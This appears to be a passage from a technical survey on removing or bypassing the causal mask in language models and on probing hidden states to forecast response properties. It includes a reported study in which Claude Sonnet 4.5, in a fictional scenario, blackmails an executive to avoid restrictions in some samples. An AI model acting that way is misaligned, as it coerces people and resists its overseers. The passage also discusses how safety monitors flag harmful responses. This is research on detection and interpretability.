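*LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) adapts a causal model to work without its mask. It first lets every position attend to every other, then trains the model in two stages.

The first stage is masked next-token prediction. LLM2Vec replaces some tokens with an underscore and trains the model to recover them from the words on both sides. In "The _ was muddy", the model has to predict "bank". BERT would make this prediction at the blank, but LLM2Vec makes it at "The", because a decoder-only model has already learned to predict each token from the position before it. Training therefore encourages the model to use "muddy" when computing the state at "The".

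The second stage is contrastive training, which teaches the model to represent whole sentences. The model processes each sentence twice with different random parts of the network switched off, which gives two slightly different vectors. Training pulls these two together and pushes them away from the vectors of other sentences.

Both stages use English Wikipedia, which the models had probably already seen, so the training should add little new knowledge. The training uses LoRA, which changes only small added matrices. For a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the first stage takes 100 minutes on one GPU and the second takes three hours. After training, computing an embedding requires no extra tokens. However, like BERT, the converted model can't generate text with an ordinary key-value cache.

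These are the averages on the 56 English MTEB datasets, without any labelled training data:

| Model | Causal mask | Mask removed, no training | After masked-token training | After contrastive training as well | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sheared-Llama-1.3B** | 35.05 | | 41.43 | 49.42 | 39.10 |
| **Llama-2-7B** | 44.54 | | 45.70 | 55.36 | 45.36 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 42.46 | 46.86 | 49.43 | 56.80 | 50.26 |
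| **Llama-3-8B** | 43.98 | 30.56 | 48.84 | 56.23 | 45.32 |

For the two models with an empty cell, removing the mask without training also lowered the score on a smaller set of 15 tests.

In all four models, contrastive training adds more than unmasking and masked-token training combined. That part of the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the mask, since BERT, which never had a causal mask, also gains 7 points from contrastive training. Before contrastive training, LLM2Vec clearly beats echo embeddings in two models, matches them in Llama-2-7B and falls slightly behind in Mistral-7B, while processing half as many tokens.

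BehnamGhader and colleagues tested whether early positions had learned to use later text. They took the sentences with shared openings from the echo experiments and compared only the states at those openings. After masked-token training, Sheared-Llama's states were clearly more similar for paraphrases than for sentences with different endings.

Mistral-7B is the exception, since removing its mask helps even without training. BehnamGhader and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through each model with and without the mask. Mistral's hidden states barely changed, while those of the Llama models changed a lot. The researchers speculate that Mistral's developers trained it partly with a prefix mask.

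### How much unmasking adds after fine-tuning

BehnamGhader and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on the 1.5 million labelled examples from the echo experiments. Models with unmasking and masked-token training scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than causal ones, but the causal models used weighted mean pooling, which puts them at a disadvantage. Mistral scored 63.20 with the mask and this pooling, and 64.80 without the mask. Springer and colleagues got 63.98 from a causal Mistral with last-token pooling, so about half of Mistral's gain may come from the pooling, although the two groups used different versions of the model.

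*Causal2Vec* reports the opposite result. It fine-tuned several base models with and without the mask, and for most of them removing the mask lowered the average score over 30 MTEB datasets. Mistral-7B was again the exception. *Causal2Vec* seems to have skipped masked-token training before fine-tuning the unmasked models, which may explain the disagreement. Since many unmasked embedding models start from Mistral, its unusual tolerance may also have made unmasking look more reliable than it is.

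In 2026, some developers of embedding models still keep the causal mask, while others remove it. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes three models with 480 million to 10 billion parameters, all of which use mean pooling and no causal mask. The two smaller ones use the Qwen3 architecture, even though Qwen's own embedding models keep the mask. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reports a substantial improvement from removing the mask in models that search for pages as images. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026) describes models for online shopping that keep the mask and take the embedding from an end token.

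*ShiftRAG* (2026) argues that retraining without the mask is necessary because embeddings made with the mask and without it form separate clusters in a plot. The plot shows that the two kinds of embedding differ, but not that either is better for search.

How the mask is removed seems to matter a lot. *How Do Decoder-Only LLMs Perceive Users?* (2026) tested models that turn records of people's behaviour on Alipay, a Chinese payment service, into embeddings. Opening attention to later tokens gradually during training, after a warm-up phase, gave better results than keeping the causal mask.

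In *Learn Before Represent* (2026), the causal version did better than the version with the mask removed. The model had first learned to compress text into a few tokens from left to right, and the researchers think that removing the mask afterwards disrupted this ability. The result may therefore be due more to changing the mask late in training than to any advantage of the causal mask itself.

### Word meaning with the mask removed

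Access to later words can weaken a state's information about earlier ones. Feng and colleagues trained probes on the published LLM2Vec versions of two Llama models. In five-word sentences, masked-token training let states at early words reflect the object at the end, much as in BERT. But information about the subject became harder to recover from states at later words, whereas in the causal model it stayed fairly stable. One possible reason is that attention weights sum to 1, so attention to later words leaves less for earlier ones.

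Contrastive training largely restored the information about earlier words while keeping the information about later ones. It also gave the best results on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

Later context mattered less than one might expect on other tests. The ordinary causal models predicted human ratings of how concrete a word is in its sentence about as well as BERT did. Unmasking the models and training them to predict masked tokens made these predictions worse, and contrastive training did not consistently improve on the causal models.

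### Unmasking only the prompt

Katz and colleagues turned existing chat models into prefix models, which drop the mask over the prompt and keep it for the answer. They treated the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's message as separate blocks. Position *i* can attend to position *j* if

$$j \le i \quad\text{or}\quad i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same prompt block}$$

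The first word of the user's message can then draw on the whole message. The system prompt still can't attend to the message, so all users can share its cache. The cache works normally during the answer because the prompt's states no longer change.

The researchers fine-tuned seven models on 170,000 examples from eight sets of reasoning questions, once with the causal mask and once with the block mask. Every model's average accuracy was 0.8 to 6.0 points higher with the block mask. The 6-point gain in Qwen2.5-3B is probably inflated, because half of it comes from HellaSwag, a story-completion test where the causal version scored only 66.7%, against 90.7% for a causal Llama model of about the same size. Four of the seven models did worse on HellaSwag with the block mask.

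Unmasking the prompt does not always help. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), a 24-layer model plans chemical syntheses. With one type of prompt, its first suggestion was correct for 22.5% of targets with a causal mask and 13.8% with the prompt unmasked. The causal version also had higher top-1 and top-10 scores with every other prompt type tested.

Unmasking the prompt does nothing for early positions in the answer. The first word of a response still can't attend to the last.

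### A context token from a small encoder

Causal2Vec keeps the causal mask and adds a summary of the text to the start of the input. A small bidirectional encoder with 110 million parameters processes the whole text and averages its final states into one vector. A two-layer network converts this vector to the size of the large model's token vectors, and the result goes in front of the text as a context token. Every token of the text can attend to it from the first layer on.

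The mask still works as usual, but the proof of the causal constraint assumes that the vector entering at each position depends only on that position's token. The context token's vector depends on the whole text, so the states after it can too. Their only information about later words is what the encoder fits into that one vector.

Causal2Vec forms the embedding by concatenating the final states at the context token and the end token, which doubles the length of the vector. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 33 GPU hours, and producing an embedding takes about as long as with the ordinary model. On the full 56 datasets, the Mistral version scored 66.10, compared with 64.80 for LLM2Vec and 64.68 for echo.

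Only part of the improvement comes from giving early positions a summary. These are the averages on the 30-dataset subset after fine-tuning:

| | Sheared-Llama-1.3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary causal model, last token** | 61.81 | 64.84 |
| **Context token added, last token** | 62.19 | 65.44 |
| **Context token added, both states joined** | 62.83 | 65.85 |
| **No context token, encoder's embedding joined at the end** | 61.92 | 65.02 |

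The context token adds 0.38 and 0.60 points, and using its final state in the embedding adds a similar amount. The last row suggests that the gain doesn't come simply from combining two models. Neither more context tokens nor a larger encoder helped.

When the input already began with a summary, also removing the mask lowered the score by about 0.3 points in two Llama models and 0.1 in Mistral. Direct access to later words evidently brought no further benefit.

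### Copying the summary from layer to layer

Token Prepending gets its summary from the model itself and needs no training. Fu and colleagues put a placeholder token before the text and end the prompt with a request for a one-word summary. After each early layer, they copy the state at the last position to the placeholder:

$$h_{\text{placeholder}}^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_{\text{last}}^{(\ell)}$$

In the next layer, every token of the text can attend to the copy. The procedure stops after about eight layers, and the rest of the model runs normally.

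Copying breaks the causal constraint on purpose. The mask remains intact, but the proof also assumes that information moves between positions only through attention, and the copy carries it from the last position straight to the front. The three-number example shows what happens. The text is again 1, 2, 4 with equal attention, and the last number then changes to 10. An extra token with the value 0 goes in front, or, for Causal2Vec, a context token with the average of the text. These are the values at the first number of the text:

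| Token in front | Ending 4, layers 1 and 2 | Ending 10, layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Empty token** | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 |
| **Context token** | 1.67, 2 | 2.67, 3.5 |
| **Token Prepending** | 0.5, 1.13 | 0.5, 1.88 |

With Token Prepending, the ending affects the first number only from the second layer on, because there is no summary to copy before then. The method doesn't suit ordinary text generation, because each new token would change the summary and therefore the stored states.

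In Llama-2-7B, Token Prepending raised the average score on the seven similarity datasets from 70.03 to 77.19 and took only 4% more time. Echo scored 66.05 and took 67% more time. With three prompts that were more elaborate, Token Prepending raised the average by between 0.4 and 2 points.

Backward access can't explain most of the 7-point gain. When Fu and colleagues put the placeholder right after the text, where no word of the text can attend to it, the score was still 75.54. Moving the placeholder to the front therefore added only 1.65 points. Some of the rest may come from taking the embedding at layer 27 instead of the last layer, which they found consistently worse for this task.

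Fine-tuning seems to remove the benefit of Token Prepending. Causal2Vec reports that models fine-tuned with it scored 61.66 (Sheared-Llama) and 64.93 (Mistral) on the paper's 30 datasets, almost the same as the ordinary causal models.

### One summary per sentence

A single vector may be too small to summarise a long document. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* therefore divides the text into sentences, puts a placeholder before each one, and adds another set of placeholders at the front of the document, one per sentence. Between layers, the method copies the state at the end of each sentence to the placeholder before it, and from there to the matching placeholder at the front. The first word of the document can then attend to a separate summary of every sentence. The embedding is the mean of all the states from a middle layer.

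The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B without fine-tuning. The first two columns of scores are averages over seven search datasets and over four search tasks with up to 8,192 tokens per text, and the times are for the seven search datasets:

| Method | Search | Long documents | Sentence similarity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text once, mean** | 20.3 | 26.4 | | 1.00× |
| **Echo, mean** | 21.1 | 23.8 | 64.5 | 3.45× |
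| **Token Prepending, last token** | 7.8 | 5.4 | 68.5 | 1.04× |
| **Token Prepending, mean** | 19.8 | 26.9 | | 1.15× |
| **Hierarchical Token Prepending** | 24.8 | 28.5 | 53.6 | 1.18× |

The hierarchical version is best in search overall but far behind on sentence similarity, perhaps because separate summaries add little when the text is a single short sentence. Even in search, it scored below echo on financial questions, 8.8 against 11.6.

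All these search scores are low compared with those of trained models. On SciFact, a test about scientific claims, the hierarchical method scored 46.7 with Mistral. NV-Embed-v2, which developers built by removing Mistral's mask and fine-tuning the model, scored 80.9.

Adding the hierarchical summaries to NV-Embed-v2 raised its score on three search datasets by 1.6 to 2.2 points. This model has no causal mask, so its early positions could already attend to the whole text. The summaries must help it in some other way, for instance by making the content of each sentence easier to find. The same effect could explain part of the gain in causal models.

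### Diffusion language models

In a basic masked diffusion model, which fills in blanks over several rounds, the state at the first word of a response can reflect every word in the current draft, including later ones. If the draft is "The bank was _", the state at "The" can't yet reflect the ending. Once the model has filled in "muddy", the state at "The" can reflect that word in the next round.

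The final round still computes its states from a draft with at least one blank, so getting early states that reflect the complete response requires running the finished text through the model once more.

*PreDiff-LM* (2026) combines causal and bidirectional attention in the reverse arrangement of a prefix model. The prompt keeps its causal mask because the model starts from the weights of an ordinary causal model, while the answer's tokens can attend to the prompt and to one another. Prompt positions never attend to the answer, so an unfinished draft can't change their states.

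Without a cache for the answer, each round recomputes every position in the answer. A 256-token answer written in 64 rounds therefore takes 16,384 state updates per layer, compared with about 256 for a causal model with a cache. The positions within a round run in parallel, so the difference in time is smaller than the difference in computation.

Writing the answer in blocks of 32 tokens and caching each finished block reduces the total to 2,048 updates for the same number of rounds. But a state near the beginning can then reflect at most the first 32 tokens of the answer, so most of the causal limitation returns when the answer is long.

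Access to later text doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, trained tiny recurrent models to look up an entry from a short table after a long stretch of misleading text. The bidirectional versions, which fill in blanks as diffusion models do, had access to the question before they processed the table. Three of their ten training runs succeeded, compared with one of ten for the causal version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When training increased the distance to the question gradually, both versions succeeded equally often. These models are too small to show whether the same is true of large transformers. In Ok and Lee's experiments, the diffusion model handled a passage at the end of the prompt better than causal models did.

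Most chatbots in 2026 are still decoder-only, but developers also use diffusion models for text embedding. *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out that these models attend in both directions from the start, so developers don't have to remove a mask and retrain them. One such model, pplx-embed-v1-4b, is among the stronger embedding models that *Bekko Embedding* recommends. However, *Qwen Goes Brrr* (2026) found that it scored well below the best Qwen3 models in a Ukrainian document search. The researchers think more training on Ukrainian text might improve it, so the gap may have little to do with the mask.

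## Which positions can hold a property of a whole response

A response-level property is a fact about a whole response, such as its final verdict, its tone or whether it contradicts itself. Researchers use probes to try to read these properties from a chatbot's hidden states, for example to stop a harmful answer before the model finishes it. In a decoder-only model, a hidden state can contain a response-level property as a fact only if the text up to its position already determines it. Hidden states at earlier positions can contain only a forecast. Some forecasts are very accurate, so it can seem that a probe could read the property at any position.

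### When the text settles a property

The text settles a property at the point after which no continuation could change it. That point can be anywhere from the prompt to the last token:

| Property | Where the text settles it | Positions that can hold it as a fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The prompt asks for French or assigns a persona** | in the prompt | all positions after the instruction |
| **The story includes an owl** | at the word "owl" | that word and everything after it |
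| **The model refuses the request** | usually in the first sentence or two | everything after that |
| **The last sentence contradicts the first** | in the last sentence | the end of that sentence |
| **The response is 212 tokens long** | at the end token | the end token |

The first row is about the instruction, such as a request for French. At the start of the response, a state can represent this request, but it can hold only a prediction of the whole response's language. That prediction is nearly always right, though the model could still switch to English halfway through.

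Many properties can be confirmed partway through a response but can't be ruled out until it ends. Once a story includes an owl, nothing later can change that, but a story without one could still introduce it in the last sentence. The same is true of contradictions and harmful content, so a monitor can identify a harmful response early but has to wait until the end to clear one.

A response that opens like a refusal may not end as one. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, took factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and pushed the model's hidden state towards refusing just before it answered. The push could make every response open like a refusal, but only about a third of those responses ended as refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state had the same result. A refusal that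 the model begins without interference is probably more stable, because its own hidden states make refusing more likely.

Length is the extreme case, because the state at the last word doesn't yet reflect that the response stops there. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how well models follow length instructions, probes for length at the first generated token, to test for a forecast, and at the last token, to test for a count of what the model has written.

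Positions after the response can hold all these properties as facts. If the user then asks "Did you contradict yourself?", every token of that question can attend to the whole response. The same is true of every token in a second copy of the response. The states at early positions in the original response don't change when later tokens are added.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) substitutes likely alternatives at each token of a response, samples continuations and records how often each final answer comes up. This shows when the response's final answer became settled. The distribution of answers can change dramatically partway through the response. Before such a change, a hidden state can contain at most the probabilities of the possible final answers.

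### The limit on forecasts

A hidden state can't contain more information about the rest of the response than its prefix does. Let $p_t$ be the probability, given the text up to position *t*, that the whole response will have some yes-or-no property. The best possible probe at that position predicts whichever outcome is more likely, so its accuracy is at most the average of $\max(p_t,\, 1-p_t)$ over the prefixes in the test.

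Suppose a model writes a page of reasoning about a court case and ends with "guilty" or "not guilty", drawing its tokens at random. For half of the prompts, the verdict comes out one way 95% of the time. For the other half, each verdict comes out 50% of the time. The best probe on the prompt gets 95% right in the first group and 50% in the second:

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.725$$

No probe on the prompt can correctly predict more than 72.5% of the sampled verdicts in the long run, regardless of its size or which layers it reads. A probe that reads the state after the verdict could identify every verdict correctly.

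Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case with the property than to a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the lopsided prompts lean towards "guilty" as often as towards "not guilty", the best probe in the example has an AUROC of 0.84. Yet this probe gives the same score to every response to a given prompt, even if one ends in "guilty" and another in "not guilty".

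The probability of a verdict is a different kind of property because the prompt and the model's weights determine it. The state at the end of the prompt could therefore contain "95% guilty" as an exact fact, but the network would have to compute that number in one pass, and the number depends on all the pages of reasoning the model might write.

An experiment on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the difference between a rate and an outcome. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions in the hidden states that correspond to emotion words such as "desperate". They wrote six versions of a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid restrictions, and sampled 50 responses to each. Prompts that led to more blackmail tended to have a higher reading along the "desperate"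 direction at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the response.

The state at that colon is identical for all 50 responses to a prompt, so it can track only how often blackmail occurs. In one such scenario the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time, and the state at the colon could not have distinguished those responses from the rest.

### Missing information and missing computation

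Whether an early state could in principle contain a later verdict depends on how the model picks its tokens. With random sampling, the model hasn't yet made the choices that lead to the verdict, so the information doesn't exist when it reads the prompt. Fixing the random seed makes the response repeatable but doesn't help a probe, because the network never receives the seed.

Deterministic decoding picks each token by a fixed rule, usually by taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). The prompt then determines the whole response, so the 72.5% limit in the verdict example rises to 100%. The only remaining barrier is computation, because the network would have to work out in one pass what it would otherwise work out over hundreds of passes, each of which can use the tokens written before it. The theory of chain of thought suggests that a decoder of fixed depth can't do this for every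 problem.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared the two kinds of decoding. They trained linear probes on states at the end of mathematics problems to predict whether the model would solve them, either in one greedy attempt or by a majority vote over five sampled attempts. They also trained classifiers that used only the words of the question or its length. The table gives the AUROC of the probe and of the better text classifier:

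| Model | Outcome | Solved | Probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | greedy | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| | majority vote | 76.3% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | greedy | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| | majority vote | 82.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | greedy | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| | majority vote | 58.3% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning** | majority vote | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
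| **GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning** | majority vote | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning** | majority vote | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that greedy results are generally easier to predict, probably because they contain less noise. Only one of the three Qwen models clearly shows this pattern. A majority vote also removes some of the randomness, so the comparison is a weak test of how much sampling limits prediction. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with greedy decoding, question length was a better predictor than the linear probe, but a nonlinear probe on the same hidden states did slightly better than length, at 0.75.

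In GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer. This would be expected if more sampled choices came between the prompt and the answer. But a nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest reasoning level, so the prompt state must have contained information that the linear probe missed. The model also failed on only 8% of the problems at that level, which left few failures for training the probes.

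The same researchers tested how well the prompt state represents a probability by using probes to predict the share of sampled attempts that would succeed on problems from a school mathematics competition. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, was 0.64 for both Qwen2.5-Math models and between 0.40 and 0.58 for GPT-OSS-20B. The states therefore contained only a rough estimate of the model's chance of success. The GPT-OSS figures are probably too low, because five attempts per problem give only a rough measure of the success rate. Probes predicting how hard the problems are for human students, which doesn't depend on sampling from the model, reached 0.83 to 0.87.

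### What the end of the prompt holds

Probes can predict many properties of a response from the prompt state. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the prompt states of four chat models and four base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding, so the prompt determined every label.

The probes predicted the length of the response and the number of reasoning steps, with strong correlations in the chat models and weaker ones in the base models. They also predicted, with better-than-chance accuracy, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether its answer would be correct. They remained better than chance on a second dataset for each task. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their answers, their estimates were much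 worse than the probes'.

Dong and colleagues call this planning, but the classification probes only had to beat a random baseline. A request for an essay usually gets a longer answer than a request for a date, and a probe can detect that difference even if the model has no plan. The results don't carry over directly to sampled responses, for which Dong and colleagues suggest predicting an average over several samples or a whole distribution.

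Individual words are much harder to predict. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token a given number of places ahead. In all three models tested, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only token frequency.

A refusal is easier to forecast because it usually starts at the first token, which the model already has to predict from the last prompt state. Kazei asked three small models 784 factual questions, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. A probe on the last prompt state distinguished refusals from wrong answers better than the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question. The margin was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, the last of which is within the noise.

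It was harder to predict whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, and its hidden state added at most 3 points, again within the noise. But the hidden state of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points on two other sets of trivia questions, so how much a prompt state contains about a property can vary greatly between models of similar size.

Forecasts of correctness may work best for questions of fact. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the method was much weaker on school mathematics, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7. One pass may be enough to determine whether a model can recall a fact, while success at mathematics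 depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet.

Even neighbouring positions at the end of a prompt can hold different properties. Chat programs put template tokens after the user's message to mark where it ends and where the reply begins. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the message with the last template token in three chat models. Both positions can attend to the whole message.

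The model accepted some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones, which made it possible to separate harmfulness from refusal. At the last token of the message, the states of these requests mostly grouped by harmfulness, but at the last template token they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Leaving out the template tokens lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2. A probe on the user's last word would therefore mostly detect whether the request is harmful, even if the researcher meant it to predict refusal.

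Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar shift for emotions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight messages, such as one from a user who had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. They measured activation along emotion directions at the end of the user's message, at the colon before the reply, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the end of the user's message. Because the experiment covered only 20 tokens of each reply, it doesn't show whether the readings at the colon would also predict those across a long answer.

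### Testing whether any token will do

If a model carried a mood or a decision through its whole response, a probe could read it at any token. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a state and didn't find one. Their emotion directions mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. A character's underlying feelings showed up only when they mattered for the text.

They also trained a probe to detect a lasting emotional state, using dialogues in which characters expressed their feelings, hid them or talked about something else. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues of the same kinds ranged from 39% to 83%. But on ordinary documents its readings were very weak, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content.

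If one position in a transformer holds a lasting state, later positions can retrieve it through attention when needed, so the model doesn't have to repeat it at every position. Sofroniew and colleagues mention this as one way the model could track a character's emotions without a signal that a simple probe could find at every position.

Dong and colleagues measured how forecasts change during a response. They applied the probes they had trained on the prompt to evenly spaced positions in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an initial plan, followed by a phase of more local word choice and then a clearer picture as the context builds up.

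The dip in the middle may have a simpler explanation. A longer prefix never contains less information about the outcome than a shorter one, and the middle positions can still attend to the prompt state where the forecast was readable. But the probes were trained to detect the forecast as it is represented at the end of a prompt. They may have failed in the middle because the model stores the forecast there in another form, or doesn't copy it there at all. Training a separate probe for each position would help distinguish these possibilities.

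*Why2Speak* (2026) probed for a model's decision at four points in its chain of thought. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, statistically no better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only text. At the end of the reasoning it rose to 0.976, but by then the probe may only be detecting what the model has just written.

Probes can read the answer to easier questions much earlier. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes on DeepSeek-R1 identified the final answer to general knowledge questions well above chance before the model began to reason. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the answer became readable much more gradually.

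If a probe can read an answer from the middle of the reasoning, the model hasn't necessarily decided on that answer. Just before the model writes the "B" in "so it could be B", its state has to favour that letter, whether or not the model ends up choosing it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) therefore probes the same position for both the final answer and the option the model is about to name.

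The claim that a property can be read from any token therefore holds only for properties that the prompt determines or makes nearly certain. Even then, a probe may have to be trained for the position it reads. For other properties, a reading from an arbitrary token is a prediction, and its accuracy can range from near chance to near perfect across the tokens of a single response.

### Training on one label per response

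Researchers often have only one label for each response, such as "harmful" or "harmless". The simplest way to train a probe that works during generation is to give every token the label of the whole response. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic explain the problem with this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text, and only one later turns harmful. The shared text has the same hidden states in both but is labeled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training pushes the probe to give it a 50% chance of being harmful.

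A prediction of 50% is correct as a forecast but wrong as a judgement of the text so far. Labelling every token with the outcome trains a forecaster, and a monitor that stops responses based on its forecasts will sometimes stop text that contains nothing harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues make two changes. They average the probe's scores over a short run of consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token can't raise an alarm. They also weight the training error at each position by

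$$w_t = \frac{\exp(z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

where $z_t$ is the averaged score, high if the probe considers the text harmful, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If a harmful response has scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions and $\tau$ is 1, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. Low scores on the harmless opening then cost the probe almost nothing. In a harmless response, any high score receives most of the weight, so false alarms remain costly.

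*TRACE* (2026) uses a recurrent detector that gives each token a hazard $q_t$ between 0 and 1 and combines the hazards into a running risk:

$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

The risk can only rise, which suits a property such as harmful content that later text can't remove. But small hazards add up, so if each of 100 tokens has a hazard of 1%, the risk reaches 63% even though no single token stands out. The detector also learns from one label per response, so the point where the risk crosses a threshold doesn't show where the harmful content begins, as *TRACE* acknowledges.

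Labels for individual tokens would solve this problem, but they are hard to produce. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes two attempts. In the first, the researchers marked tokens whose probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored one. In the second, they asked GPT-4o mini to make a harmful response harmless by deleting words, and marked the deleted words. They checked the results by hand and found neither method reliable, so they used a rule based on parts of speech, which had performed best in their preliminary tests.

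*ForeSight* (2026) avoids the mismatch because forecasting is its stated aim. Its predictor reads the states after the first generated token and estimates whether an outside evaluator will judge the finished response harmful. When responses are sampled, two that share a prompt and a first token get the same score, even if only one of them is harmful.

Averaging over positions also mixes states that can reflect a property with states that can only predict it. If a 200-token response contradicts itself in its last ten tokens, only the states at those tokens can reflect the contradiction, and they make up 5% of the average. The earlier states can contain only signs that a contradiction was likely. A probe for a property that appears late should therefore read the end of the response or a token after it. If the property appears early but not immediately, leaving out the opening may be enough.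 For example, Sofroniew and colleagues computed emotion directions from short stories by averaging the states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

### Separating a forecast from a cue in the prompt

A probe may predict a response well because the prompt contains an obvious cue, and in the extreme case the cue accounts for all of the probe's success. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined a probe that seemed to identify with 100% accuracy whether a model was reasoning deductively, inductively or abductively (to the best explanation). Each type of reasoning came from a different dataset. After the researchers removed the effect of the task format, accuracy fell to chance.

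The usual control is a classifier that receives only the text of the prompt. If the probe scores higher, the network has computed something that the text classifier couldn't, such as whether the model can recall the answer. The hidden state can't contain anything about the prompt that isn't in its text, so the probe's margin over the classifier depends on how good the classifier is.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to solve 444 programming tasks and trained a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881. To control for prompt length, Di Cicco removed its linear effect from the states, and the AUROC was still 0.842. Prompt length alone gave 0.657.

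The result isn't due to length alone, but length is a weak baseline. On tasks from the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier using only the words of the question reached an AUROC of up to 0.86, while their best probe reached 0.91. There is no similar test for Qwen3-4B, so much of Di Cicco's result could come from recognising types of task that the model often fails.

A stricter control compares several responses to the same prompt. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the arithmetic. AUROC compares pairs of attempts, one successful and one not. If a fraction $\lambda$ of these pairs come from the same problem, then

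$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for both attempts in a within-problem pair, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. When a study includes only one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and even a high pooled AUROC can't show whether the probe detects anything beyond the problem's difficulty.

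Bulut rebuilt, as closely as public data allowed, a published probe that predicted success from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. After four tokens, its pooled AUROC was 0.849 and its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. The within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested. On 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty that used nothing from the attempt itself reached an AUROC of 0.873.

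In a separate test with two small models, Bulut added signals from the first 512 tokens to a predictor that used only the question and the model's identity. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.054 to +0.167, which is too wide to rule out a moderate effect.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did find a signal that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. The study tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, on short logic puzzles. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. In 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time.

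This is consistent with the limit on forecasts, because the two answers have different prefixes after 48 sampled tokens. Much of the signal was also in the visible text, since a language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. The within-question results on school mathematics and on a second version of the model were too uncertain to show an effect or rule one out.

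Kirin used only responses that hadn't stated an answer in those 48 tokens, because the probe in an earlier version of his test may often have been evaluating an answer already stated in the text. That probe was given all the text before the line that begins "FINAL ANSWER". Of the 1,557 responses he checked from that version, 56% had stated the correct conclusion before that line.
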